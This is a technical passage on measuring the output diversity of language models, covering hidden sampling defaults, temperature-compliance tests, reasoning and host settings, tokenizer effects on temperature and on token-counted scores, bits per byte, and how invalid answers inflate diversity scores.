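If a script omits a setting, the service uses a default value, which the company can change even if the script stays the same. In 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99. The new value can remove up to 1% of the probability at each token, compared with 0.1% before. In a 500-token story, up to five tokens that would have come from the unlikely tail must now come from the more likely tokens that remain. The change is small, but it affects the rare words that raise lexical diversity, so answers saved before it could differ in diversity from answers collected afterwards.

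A response sometimes includes the settings used. An example response for GPT-5.4 Pro in the documentation of Cloudflare, another hosting company, lists a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.98, so a tester who assumed that temperature 1 meant no truncation would be wrong in that case. These returned values are easy to save, but they show only what the service reports.

Open-weight models can have hidden defaults too. A developer may publish a configuration file with recommended sampling settings alongside the weights, and the serving software may use it to fill in any value a request leaves out. Two models on the same server could then sample differently when given the same script. The tester should look for such a file, check how the installed version of the software uses it, and send every value explicitly, including those that switch a rule off, such as a top-p of 1.

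Changing one setting can also change something unrelated. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the company's watermark (a hidden signal that identifies machine-written text) if the request uses non-default sampling settings. Some watermarks influence token selection. If this one does, changing the temperature from its default would change two parts of the sampling at once.

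### Testing compliance

A test is needed to check that a service behaves as documented. Temperature 0 makes the software pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. If a service applies this setting, repeated answers to one prompt should be almost identical, and self-distinctness should fall.

Parikh reran all the prompts at a requested temperature of 0 and counted a model as compliant if its self-distinctness over four runs fell by at least 0.05. Of the 105 models, 58 passed. The 47 that failed included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

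A model can fail this test even if it applied the setting. Four runs always contain at least one distinct answer, so self-distinctness can't go below 0.25, and a model that already scores below 0.30 can't fall by 0.05. Claude Opus 4.5 is probably one such model. Its self-distinctness over eight runs was 0.15, or about 1.2 distinct answers per prompt. Four of those runs can't contain more distinct answers than all eight, so its four-run score would be at most about 0.30.

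This floor does not explain all the failures. Claude 3 Haiku failed even though its self-distinctness of 0.52 left plenty of room for a fall. GPT-5.4 also failed, although its answers varied enough for a fall to show and OpenAI supports temperature on that model at its default reasoning setting. OpenRouter may have dropped the temperature value or turned reasoning on, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

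The test is more sensitive with more samples and with prompts that draw varied answers from the model. With 20 runs, the lowest possible self-distinctness is 0.05 instead of 0.25. A tester can also collect two separate batches at temperature 1 before trying temperature 0. The difference between those batches shows how much self-distinctness varies by chance, which is a better basis for a threshold than a fixed 0.05.

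Passing at temperature 0 doesn't prove that the service applies other values correctly. For answers that are a single token, with no reasoning or truncation, halving the temperature should square the ratio between any two answers' probabilities. Suppose a model answers "oak" 60% of the time, "maple" 30% and "pine" 10% at temperature 1. At 0.5, the shares should be

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.46} = 78\%, \qquad \frac{0.3^2}{0.46} = 20\%, \qquad \frac{0.1^2}{0.46} = 2\%,$$

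where 0.46 is the sum of the three squares. In 200 draws, the expected number of "oak" answers rises from 120 to about 157. The standard error of either count is at most seven, so a service that ignores the value would be easy to spot.

Self-distinctness can also reveal changes that the tester didn't request. In the study of answer formats, Parikh considered whether hosts might lower the temperature for JSON requests. The panel's average self-distinctness hardly changed, which makes a widespread cut unlikely. The average is weaker evidence about individual models. Self-distinctness fell from 0.56 to 0.42 for DeepSeek v3.2 and from 0.71 to 0.52 for Hermes. Parikh attributes these falls to the format, but a lower temperature on those two models would have much the same effect.

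### Separating unusual preferences from wide sampling

Once a model passes the test, its greedy answers show whether its high surprisal comes from unusual preferences or from wide sampling. Parikh kept the reference the same by scoring the greedy answers against the other models' original answers at temperature 1. These four models all had high surprisal in the main run, and their self-distinctness values also come from that run.

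| Model | Self-distinctness | Surprisal at T = 1 | Surprisal at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.62 | 5.30 | 3.32 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.71 | 3.68 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.45 | 3.23 | 2.03 |
| WizardLM-2 | 0.50 | 3.04 | 0.94 |

WizardLM-2 had the fifth-highest surprisal of the 105 models in the main run and the lowest in the greedy run. Its preferred answers are the ones nearly every other model gives, and its high score came from sampling far beyond them. Phi-4's surprisal also fell by about 2 bits, but it remained the most unusual model, so many of its preferred answers are unusual too. DeepSeek v3.2 is between the two, and sampling accounts for more than a third of its score.

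WizardLM-2 would show little of its variety at a low temperature. Someone studying training would interpret its score differently, because wide distributions also result from training. The greedy result shows only that the usual answers were still the most probable after training.

For models that ignored the setting, the rerun was a second sample at the usual settings. It can't separate preference from sampling, but it shows how repeatable the scores are. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 bits in the main run and 0.99 in the rerun. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 0.57 bits to 0.47, so even a gap averaged over 96 prompts can change by 0.1 bits when the settings stay the same.

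### Scoring the most frequent answer

Parikh's alternative for these models works without control over temperature. It computes the surprisal of only the model's most frequent answer to each prompt, then averages over the prompts.

In the tree example from the first section, the model that answered "oak" six times out of eight averaged 1.23 bits, but its most frequent answer scores only 0.15. The model that always answered "pine" scores 5.10 whether we use the average or the most frequent answer.

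The census shows the same pattern. WizardLM-2 drops from 3.04 bits to 1.95 and Mistral Nemo from 3.10 to 1.98, because much of their surprisal came from occasional answers. Fable 5, which repeats its unusual answers, rises from 1.76 to 1.81, and Sonnet 5 falls from 1.19 to 1.08. These two Claude models therefore differ by 0.73 bits on this score, which is good evidence that their preferred answers differ, even though Parikh could not control the temperature of either.

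This score reduces the influence of sampling but does not remove it. Its correlation with self-distinctness is 0.66, down from 0.83 for the ordinary score. One reason is that the most frequent answer in eight runs may not be the model's most likely answer. If a model answers "oak" 60% of the time and "maple" 40%, "maple" is the more frequent answer in 17% of eight-run samples and ties in another 23%. Parikh splits the weight equally between tied answers, so a tie between "oak" (0.15 bits) and "maple" (3.88 bits) scores 2.02 bits, although the model is more likely to answer "oak".

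This probably explains much of the difference between WizardLM-2's 1.95 bits on this score and its 0.94 under greedy decoding. The remedy is to run each prompt more times. The method also works only when answers repeat exactly, so it suits one-word and multiple-choice answers but not stories, where every sample is different.

### Reasoning defaults

Turning reasoning off raised the average surprisal of the census's 25 hybrid models, which can answer with or without reasoning, by 0.56 bits. Developers have also changed the default reasoning setting between releases. OpenAI turned reasoning off by default for GPT-5.4, but according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 uses medium effort if the request doesn't specify one. Anthropic made a similar change between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If a script relies on the default, changing only the model name from the older to the newer model in either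 pair also turns reasoning on.

The default also depends on the service used to access the model, so an "as-served" result should name the service. Sonnet 5 reasons by default through Anthropic's API, but through OpenRouter it reasons only if the request enables it. If this was true during the census, Sonnet 5's score describes the model without reasoning, and a developer calling Anthropic directly would get different behavior.

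Turning reasoning off for both models gives the cleanest match where both support it. Anthropic allows this on Opus 5 at effort levels up to high, but warns that the visible answer can then contain stray XML tags or tool calls written as text, which the tester needs to remove before scoring. GPT-6 Astra can't run without reasoning, so comparing it with GPT-5.4 would require reasoning on for both, and the tester could then no longer control GPT-5.4's temperature.

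The same effort label may not mean the same amount of reasoning. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic changed how many tokens each level allows. Logging reasoning tokens shows how much two models differ in the amount of reasoning they do. Parikh recorded token usage only from late September 2026, so the earlier census runs can't be checked this way.

Reasoning can also use up the tokens needed for the answer. On Opus 5, the length limit covers both reasoning and answer. Parikh set a limit of 1,024 tokens, and some requests produced no usable answer because the reasoning had used them all. Across the census, 0.5% of requests failed, but 7.8% of those to DeepSeek R1 did. If a model reasons longer before unusual answers, the limit removes those answers more often and makes the model look more conventional.

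The census result on reasoning is compatible with the Olmo 3 test because surprisal and embedding distance measure different things. If a model always answers "oak" with reasoning and always answers "pine" without it, its surprisal changes by nearly 5 bits, but the embedding distance between its own answers is zero in both cases.

The models and tasks also differed. The 25 hybrids, which come from many developers and have an official mode without reasoning, answered one-word questions with no correct answer. The Olmo checkpoints come from one family trained to reason first. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed that reasoning with an empty block and used longer tasks, some of which had correct answers. To compare the results properly, a tester would need to score both sets of models on the same prompts with both kinds of metric.

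### Hosts and numerical precision

Companies that serve the same open weights may use different software, default settings and numerical precision. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer bits, but the rounding shifts the logits slightly. If "oak" has a logit of 2.00 and "maple" 1.95, a shift of 0.1 in one of them can reverse their order. The same shift hardly matters when one token's logit is far higher than the others. In a long answer, one changed token early on can alter everything after it.

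Two setups of the same model can differ as much as two model generations. Parikh's local 8-bit run of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and the hosted run differ by 1.67 bits, slightly more than DeepSeek v3.2 differs from its predecessor.

The Nemotron result does not show that 8-bit precision caused the gap, because the two runs may also have differed in chat template, reasoning mode or sampling settings. The most common answer changed in 38 of the 96 categories. A difference in temperature alone would not readily explain this, since temperature does not change which token is most likely. Some of the changes could be due to chance in categories where two answers were about equally common. A tester could isolate the effect of precision by running the weights locally at 8-bit and at full precision with everything else unchanged.

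OpenRouter may send requests for an open-weight model to any of several hosts. If one host's version always answers "oak" and another's always answers "maple", splitting requests evenly between them makes a model with no variety look as if it has 1 bit of entropy. Restricting all requests to one named host ("pinning") prevents this. Parikh pinned the host for both DeepSeek models on some categories in an earlier version of the census. The difference between the models appeared again, so different hosts did not cause it.

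### A procedure for served models

These steps apply to every model in the comparison, including models from companies whose rules differ from those above.

1. Read the current documentation for the model and the service, and save a dated copy.
2. Send every sampling and reasoning setting explicitly, and don't let the script drop a rejected setting and try again without saying so.
3. Pin the host and, where the service allows it, the precision.
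4. Use the exact model name. OpenAI's name "gpt-5.6", for instance, is an alias that currently leads to GPT-5.6 Sol.
5. Save the date, the full request, the settings and model name returned, the host, the number of reasoning tokens and the reason the answer ended.
6. Run the compliance test before collecting the main data and again afterwards.
7. Report the score for the most frequent answer alongside the ordinary score.

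The dates matter because a service can change how it handles a setting. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its own settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models, but since then it has passed the value on to Anthropic. The same script could therefore produce different amounts of reasoning before and after that date, and researchers would need a dated log to connect a change in diversity to the change in OpenRouter's handling.

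What the tester can claim depends on what the checks confirm.

| Result of the checks | Claim the data can support |
|---|---|
| Both models apply the settings, and reasoning and host are under control | A matched-setting comparison, over a range of temperatures if needed |
| One model has a fixed but documented temperature, truncation rule and reasoning mode, and the other can be set to match | A matched-setting comparison at that one setting |
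| Either model uses unknown settings, or ignores the requested ones without a documented value | An as-served comparison only |

By this standard, much of the census supports only claims about models as served. Parikh says this about the most conventional models, most of which ignored the temperature setting, because their scores combine the effects of training with those of the provider's sampling and reasoning defaults. If the weights are public, a tester can avoid this limit by running both models on the same local software. With closed models, the tester can still report that users of the newer model got less varied answers through a named service on given dates, but not that training made the answers less varied.

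## Tokenizer changes: what they do to sampling and to scores

Running two models on the same local software removes differences between hosts, but each model still uses its own tokenizer, and developers sometimes change the tokenizer between releases. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 has an updated tokenizer that can produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for the same input, depending on the content. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison writes that, as far as he can tell, Opus 4.7 is the first Claude model to change the tokenizer.

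Changing the tokenizer affects both the sampling and the scoring in a diversity comparison. Temperature and truncation act on tokens, so the same settings can produce different text. Many scores also count tokens, so they can change even if the text doesn't.

### The same settings on different tokens

Suppose two models name a tree, and both answer "oak" 40% of the time, "redwood" 30% and "redbud" 30%. One has a whole-word tokenizer with a token for each tree. The other has a splitting tokenizer, so it first draws either "oak" (0.4) or "red" (0.6), and after "red" it draws "wood" or "bud" with equal probability. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, the two models give the same answers equally often. At other settings they don't. (The numbers are invented, and the probabilities are in the order oak, redwood, redbud.)

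| Setting | Whole-word tokenizer | Splitting tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 (1.57 bits) | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 (1.57 bits) |
| T = 0.5 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 (1.53 bits) | 0.31, 0.35, 0.35 (1.58 bits) |
| T = 2 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.32 (1.58 bits) | 0.45, 0.28, 0.28 (1.54 bits) |
| T = 1, top-p 0.65 | Oak and one other (0.99 bits) | All three (1.57 bits) |
| T = 1, top-p 0.55 | Oak and one other (0.99 bits) | Redwood and redbud (1.00 bit) |

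Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy with the whole-word tokenizer and raises it with the splitting tokenizer. The splitting tokenizer combines the probabilities of "redwood" and "redbud" in the first draw, which makes "red" the most likely token, so a low temperature favors it over "oak". A temperature sweep of these two models would give entropy curves that slope in opposite directions. In ordinary text, a lower temperature usually reduces entropy with either tokenizer, but the size of the reduction can differ.

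The formula shows where the difference comes from. If a string $s$ consists of tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_m$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$q_T(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(t_i \mid t_{<i})^{1/T}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{v} p(v \mid t_{<i})^{1/T},$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The numerators multiply to the string's original probability raised to the power $1/T$, which is the same for both tokenizers. For "redwood" at T = 0.5 it is 0.3², or 0.09. The denominators differ. The whole-word tokenizer divides 0.09 by 0.34, and the splitting tokenizer divides it by 0.52 and then by 0.5. At T = 1, every $Z_i$ equals 1 and the tokenizer no longer matters.

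*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem in general terms. Each denominator depends on the probabilities of the other tokens at that step, so the division can make a higher-scoring string less probable than a lower-scoring one. In the example, "oak" is the most probable answer at T = 1 but the least probable at T = 0.5 with the splitting tokenizer.

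The problem is clearest under greedy decoding, where the whole-word model always answers "oak" and the splitting model never does, because it always starts with "red". Changing the temperature can change which word is most likely, even though the most likely next token stays the same. Because some answers take several tokens, the greedy answers in Parikh's census may not always be the models' most probable ones.

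Raising the probability of each whole string to the power $1/T$ would give both models the same distribution over answers, as long as each string had only one token sequence. But *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) shows that this generally differs from adjusting each token in turn, because under the whole-string rule the correct probability of the next token depends on everything that could follow it. Long answers have far too many possible continuations to add up.

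Smaller tokens also change where temperature has an effect. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that write one byte at a time (an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three). At many positions one byte had nearly all the probability, and most of the uncertainty fell near the boundaries of word-like chunks. Temperature has little effect where one byte is almost certain, so with small tokens it acts mainly on the few draws that start a new chunk.

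In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen3 model complete unfinished programs, and applied each sampling rule either to tokens or to single bytes while keeping the weights fixed. At a temperature of 0.7, 79.0% of the programs passed their tests with token-level sampling and 81.0% with byte-level sampling. With a top-p of 0.95, the figures were 78.7% and 80.0%. These differences are small and may be noise. They also concern accuracy, so they don't show how much diversity would change.

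### Where the prompt ends

The tokenizer can also distort the start of an answer, especially when a base model continues plain text. Software splits the prompt into tokens before the model generates anything, so no token can span the end of the prompt. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, a small Olmo 2 model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", although it gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". The probability of "ld" is so low because " world" was always a single token in the model's training data.

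A trailing space causes the same problem, because most tokenizers attach the space to the word that follows. If a tester leaves a space after the prompt "The name of a tree is", the model can no longer use its usual token for " oak". It may then produce odd fragments, which most diversity metrics would count as variety.

Ending an English prompt on a complete word, with no trailing space, usually avoids splitting a token. This works less well in Chinese or Japanese, where a token can cover several words, or with tokenizers that have multi-word English tokens. A prompt that was safe for the old model can therefore end in the middle of one of its successor's tokens.

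The loss of accuracy can be large. Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random points and had Olmo 2 predict the next character. It was right 29% of the time with ordinary tokenization and 82% with their correction. Most of those cuts fell inside words, so a prompt that ends with a complete word loses much less accuracy. For Qwen3 on Chinese text, accuracy was 33% with ordinary tokenization and 53% with the correction.

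### Several token sequences for one string

A model can usually generate the same string as more than one sequence of tokens. Even if the whole-word tokenizer always encodes "redwood" as one token, its vocabulary may also contain "red" and "wood", and the model could generate those two tokens in a row.

Because a token sequence determines its string, the chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(\text{tokens}) = H(\text{string}) + H(\text{segmentation} \mid \text{string}).$$

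The last term is the uncertainty about how the model divided a given string into tokens. Suppose the 30% for "redwood" consists of 20% for the single token and 10% for "red" plus "wood". The string entropy is still 1.57 bits, but the entropy of the token sequences is 1.85 bits. The extra 0.28 bits is 0.3, the probability of "redwood", times 0.92, the entropy of a two-to-one split. Counting distinct token sequences would therefore give four answers, although there are only three distinct strings.

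In practice the extra term seems to be small. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, used GPT-2 and BLOOM to estimate the total probability of existing texts over all their segmentations. The resulting bits per character usually differed by less than 0.5% from those obtained by scoring only the tokenizer's own segmentation. The largest difference was 2%, on transcribed speeches. Differences tended to be larger for texts with long, complex words and for informal texts such as Twitter posts. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also found that the probability of the tokenizer's own segmentation is very close to the text's total probability.

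Unusual segmentations still occur in generated text. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) found prompts for which a model produced the same output twice with different numbers of tokens. A small chance at each step can add up over a long answer. If 1 token in 1,000 started an unusual segmentation, 39% of 500-token stories would contain at least one. Restricting a model to the segmentations its tokenizer would produce prevents this, but *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) warns that it may dramatically change the probabilities of what comes next. For a diversity score, it is simpler to decode the tokens and compare the text.

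### Scores that count tokens

Entropy per token is the easiest score to misread. At T = 1, both tree models have 1.57 bits of entropy per answer. The whole-word model uses one token per answer, so it has 1.57 bits per token, while the splitting model averages 1.6 tokens per answer and has 0.98 bits per token. A tester could therefore report a 37% loss of diversity even though both models have the same distribution of answers.

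The same thing happens with real models. When Hayase and colleagues scored Olmo 2 on English text, its average loss was 2.67 nats per token. When they converted the same model to predict characters, its loss was 0.60 nats per character. Measured in bits per character, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.85 for the token version and 0.87 for the character version.

Distinct-n has the same problem if the tester counts model tokens instead of words. The answers "oak", "redwood" and "redbud" are three different words, so distinct-1 is 1. The splitting tokenizer turns them into five tokens, only four of them distinct, so distinct-1 falls to 0.8.

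EAD also depends on vocabulary size, which is part of its formula. Suppose a set of answers has 100,000 tokens, 8,000 of them distinct. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of distinct tokens is about 43,200 and EAD is 0.185. With a vocabulary of 200,000, the expected number is about 78,700 and EAD is 0.102, which is 45% lower for the same counts. Karouzos and colleagues take the vocabulary size from each model's own tokenizer, which gives comparable scores only when all the models share a tokenizer.

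The same token limit can cut texts at different lengths when tokenizers differ. Hayase and colleagues measured about 4.5 characters per token for Olmo 2 on English, so Liu's 40-token limit would allow about 180 characters with that tokenizer. If a successor used 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, the limit would allow only about 134 characters. Shorter texts are more likely to count as similar on Liu's measure, so the successor could look more repetitive. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) also warns about using the same token limit for models with different tokenizers, and prefers to stop each answer at a chosen string.

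On services that count reasoning tokens toward the limit, the new tokenizer can also leave less room for the answer. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 thinks more than Opus 4.6 at higher effort levels, which would also use up a fixed limit sooner.

Scores computed only from the decoded text avoid these counting problems. An embedding model, for example, splits both models' answers with its own tokenizer. But tokenizer differences still affect these scores, because temperature and truncation act on different tokens in each model, which changes the answers themselves.

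### Bits per byte measures prediction

Researchers often compare models with different tokenizers by bits per byte (BPB). They take a fixed text, compute how many bits the model needs to encode it, and divide by the text's length in bytes:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{tokens}}.$$

A text has the same number of bytes under every tokenizer. For the same reason, *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses the number of words to compute perplexity, another measure of how well a model predicts text.

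Bits per byte (BPB) on a fixed text is a poor measure of diversity. Suppose the text is the word "oak", which takes three bytes. A model that always answers "oak" scores 0 BPB and a model that always answers "pine" scores infinity, but neither has any diversity. The tree model from the earlier example is more diverse than both, yet its score falls between theirs, because it needs 1.32 bits for "oak", or 0.44 BPB.

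The average number of bits a model uses to encode text from a source equals the source's entropy plus a penalty for the model's mismatch with the source. The entropy of the model's own output isn't part of that sum. A successor with a lower BPB on human writing therefore predicts human writing better, but its own answers could be more or less varied than its predecessor's.

Bits per byte (BPB) reflects diversity only when the tester computes it on the model's own samples. It then estimates the entropy per byte of the model's output, but the number of bytes depends on what each model writes. If a newer model, asked to name a tree, adds "Sure! The name of a tree is" before every answer, its entropy per byte drops sharply, even though its choice of tree is as varied as before.

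### What bits per byte leaves uncorrected

*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte (BPB) also depends on the tokenizer. It tests models that have learned nothing and give every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability, so each token contributes $\log_2 V$ bits. A larger vocabulary raises the bits per token but reduces the number of tokens per byte, and these changes do not cancel in general.

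An untrained model scores 8 bits per byte if its vocabulary consists of the 256 possible bytes. Using invented token lengths, it would score 3.46 with 24,000 tokens of 4.2 bytes each and 3.83 with 200,000 tokens of 4.6 bytes each. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest score at a vocabulary size of about 24,000 tokens. The minimum was at 504 tokens for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and they found no minimum for Chinese up to about a million tokens. The score also depends on how the vocabulary is built. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English.

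Among trained models, a lower BPB was only weakly related to better performance. Schaeffer and Koyejo used models with the same number of layers, trained on the same documents but with 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between BPB and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. The strongest correlation explains less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

No replacement metric can solve the problem entirely, because Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can have all three of these properties:

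1. With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
2. Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they cut it.
3. Untrained models get the same score with any tokenizer.

The conflict arises because untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions. Developers build vocabularies from common strings, so random tokens produce common strings more often than random bytes do. If the text came from one untrained model, the first property would require that model to score better than any model with different predictions. This would include an untrained model with another tokenizer, because the second property lets the tester copy its predictions onto the first model's tokenizer without changing their score, so the two untrained models can't tie.

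BPB has the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score gives a metric with the first and third, but that metric can score models differently even when they make identical predictions. The choice of metric affects results. The unigram-normalized loss, a published alternative, compares the probability of each token with the token's overall frequency. Across models, its correlation with bits per character was 0.989, but the correlation fell to 0.057 when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the differences due to model size.

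The second property matters most for comparing output diversity. If two models produce the same texts equally often, their users get the same variety, so the models should get the same score. The entropy of whole decoded answers meets this requirement. Untrained models with different tokenizers would get different scores, but that reflects a real difference, because random bytes and random word fragments are different kinds of text.

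### Remedies, in order of preference

The best remedy is to sample both models at a temperature of 1 without truncation, because the result then doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits a string. This takes no extra effort and works with every metric. But hosted models with fixed settings, such as Opus 4.7, may still truncate by default, and a base model's long answers may contain more errors at this setting.

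Testers who need another temperature can still report an as-served result, but setting the temperature to 0.7 in both scripts is not enough to make it a matched-setting comparison.

The next step is to decode every answer to text and score it with the same word splitter for both models. Distinct-n then counts words, and EAD uses one fixed vocabulary size. For languages without spaces between words, counting characters is simpler and doesn't depend on a splitter that may handle one model's style better.

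Length limits should be in characters. Most software accepts only a token limit, so the tester can set a generous one and trim the answers afterwards. In English, 1,500 characters is about 330 tokens at 4.5 characters per token, or about 450 with a tokenizer that produces 1.35 times as many. A limit of 600 tokens, plus any the models use for reasoning, would leave room for both. Willison's tool compares token counts for the same text using Anthropic's token counter, which accepts any Claude model name. A tester can run saved answers through the tool to find the ratio for the kind of text being studied.

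When the model's probabilities are available, the tester can also estimate the entropy of whole answers. For $K$ answers $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ sampled at T = 1 without truncation,

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2 p(a_k),$$

where $p(a_k)$ is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, including the end marker. Suppose eight runs of the tree model give "oak" three times, "redwood" three times and "redbud" twice. "Oak" contributes 1.32 bits each time and the others 1.74, so the estimate is 1.58 bits. The splitting model gives the same result, because 0.6 times 0.5 is 0.3.

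This estimate also works for stories that never repeat, because the number of samples doesn't cap it as it caps entropy computed from counted answers. It measures the entropy of token sequences, which is slightly higher than the entropy of strings, by the segmentation term above.

Whole-answer entropy also rises with length and includes variety in wording. Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis of multiple-choice questions helps separate these parts. They divide the bits needed for a correct answer into three parts: giving any listed option, choosing the right one, and wording it in a particular way. They tested 49 released models whose tokenizers varied on four benchmarks, scoring each benchmark in two ways. In all 16 results, the bits for giving a listed option accounted for more of the tokenizer-related difference in BPB than the bits for choosing among the options.

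This is a reason to rescale the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, as described in the section on chat templates. Rescaling removes the effect of how likely the model is to give any listed answer at all, so a tokenizer change should disturb the result less. The method requires the total probability of each whole answer, because a per-token average would make the result depend on token count again.

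### Sampling one byte at a time

The last remedy is to convert both models to the same output units. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a model with a tokenizer has a statistically equivalent version that works on bytes. The conversion needs no retraining, but it needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which rules out most hosted models.

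ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, works as follows:

1. List every token sequence that covers the text so far and that the tokenizer could itself produce. Only the last token may run past the end of the text.
2. Compute the probability of each sequence.
3. Group the sequences by the next byte they would add, and sum the probabilities in each group.
4. Apply the temperature and truncation to these byte probabilities and draw a byte.
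5. Discard the sequences that don't match that byte, extend the rest and repeat.

In the tree example, both models start with "o" (0.4) or "r" (0.6), and after "red", "w" and "b" are equally likely. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to bytes therefore gives both models the same probabilities, 0.31 for "oak" and 0.35 for each of the others. This makes the comparison fair, but ordinary users never get this kind of sampling. ByteSampler can also apply the temperature to tokens before it adds up the probabilities. That reproduces ordinary sampling but brings the mismatch back, so a matched comparison should apply the temperature to bytes.

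Sampling bytes is slower because the model runs about once per byte instead of once per token. On Llama 3.1 8B, Hayase and colleagues measured 183 bytes per second for ordinary sampling and 37 for byte sampling. At those speeds, generating 16 answers of 1,500 bytes each for 100 prompts, one after another, would take about 18 hours with byte sampling and about 4 with ordinary sampling. Running answers in parallel would shorten both times.

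Correcting only the end of the prompt adds almost no time. ByteSampler can select the token that spans the end of the prompt and then continue with ordinary tokens. This took 2.84 seconds for a 512-byte answer, compared with 2.85 seconds for normal sampling. Testers who sample at a temperature of 1 need only this part of the method.

The main alternatives have other drawbacks. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) presents an exact algorithm that takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for long texts, and a faster approximation that tracks only the $K$ most promising segmentations. The table gives the computational overhead of the practical methods, as measured by Hayase and colleagues.

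| Method | Cost | Tokenizers it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ByteSampler | 37 bytes per second on Olmo 2 7B | Those of most recent open models, including Llama 3 and 4, Qwen 1 to 3 and Olmo 1 and 2 |
| Exact byte-level probabilities | 14 bytes per second on Llama 2 7B | An older type, including those of Llama 1 and 2 and the first Mistral models |
| Vieira's approximation | 500 bytes in 13 to 21 seconds on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (K = 1 to 10), compared with 14 for ByteSampler | Any in principle |

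The approximation fails when none of the segmentations it tracks can continue, which happened on 26% of test passages at K = 1 and about 1.5% at K = 3. It is also much slower than ByteSampler on long prompts. With a 1,000-byte prompt and a 100-byte answer, it took 25 to 35 seconds, while ByteSampler took 3.

The choice of method depends on both models being compared. ByteSampler supports Llama 3 but not Llama 2, and the exact method supports Llama 2 but not Llama 3. Someone comparing them would have to use a different method for each or accept the approximation for both. The exact methods treat unusual segmentations slightly differently, though Hayase and colleagues expect no significant difference in practice. Neither method supports Gemma 1 to 3 or Kimi K2.

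### When the tokenizer itself changed the model

The tokenizer may still cause a diversity gap that remains after controlling for sampling and scoring, because a model trained on different tokens can learn different probabilities. A crossed design, which pairs each model with each tokenizer, can't separate this effect from the rest of training because the old weights don't work with the new tokenizer.

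Two sets of models, TokSuite and TokEval, could give an idea of how much the tokenizer affects output diversity. Each set contains similar models trained with different tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 16 TokSuite models with 14 tokenizers, all trained on the same number of tokens, and 33 TokEval models with 24 tokenizers, all trained on the same documents in the same order. Sampling these models at a temperature of 1 on the comparison's own prompts would show how much diversity varies with the tokenizer, and repeated runs with the same tokenizer would show how much it varies by chance. The result would be only a rough guide for larger models, since the TokEval models have between 1 and 1.6 billion parameters.

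## Removing errors and formatting that count as diversity

Diversity metrics don't measure whether a text answers the prompt. If nine of ten stories are complete and the tenth turns into web-page code partway through, the tenth raises the score because it is unlike the others, perhaps by more than an original story would. Several conditions from earlier sections produce such text. A base model given a question in an unfamiliar layout may continue with more questions, a high temperature makes nonsensical tokens more likely, and a model that can't produce the requested format may write something else.

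### How a few bad answers change the score

Mean pairwise distance is especially sensitive because one bad answer affects every pair it belongs to. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers is invalid, two valid answers are $d_v$ apart on average, and any pair with an invalid answer is $d_x$ apart. The expected score is

$$D = (1-q)^2\,d_v + \left[1-(1-q)^2\right]d_x.$$

Suppose a base model and its tuned version give equally varied valid answers, with $d_v = 0.2$ for pairs of valid answers and $d_x = 0.8$ for pairs that include an invalid one (invented values). If 24% of the base model's answers are invalid, 42% of its pairs include an invalid answer and it scores 0.45. If 2% of the tuned model's answers are invalid, it scores 0.22. The tester would report that tuning halved diversity, when it only reduced the share of invalid answers.

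Those two rates are realistic. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to discard answers that were off-topic, unfinished or mixed with leaked text such as reasoning. The base models saw three worked examples before each prompt. The examples kept their lists and bold markers in one condition and were plain text in the other.

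| Model | Answers discarded |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B base, plain examples | 23.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B base, formatted examples | 9.0% |
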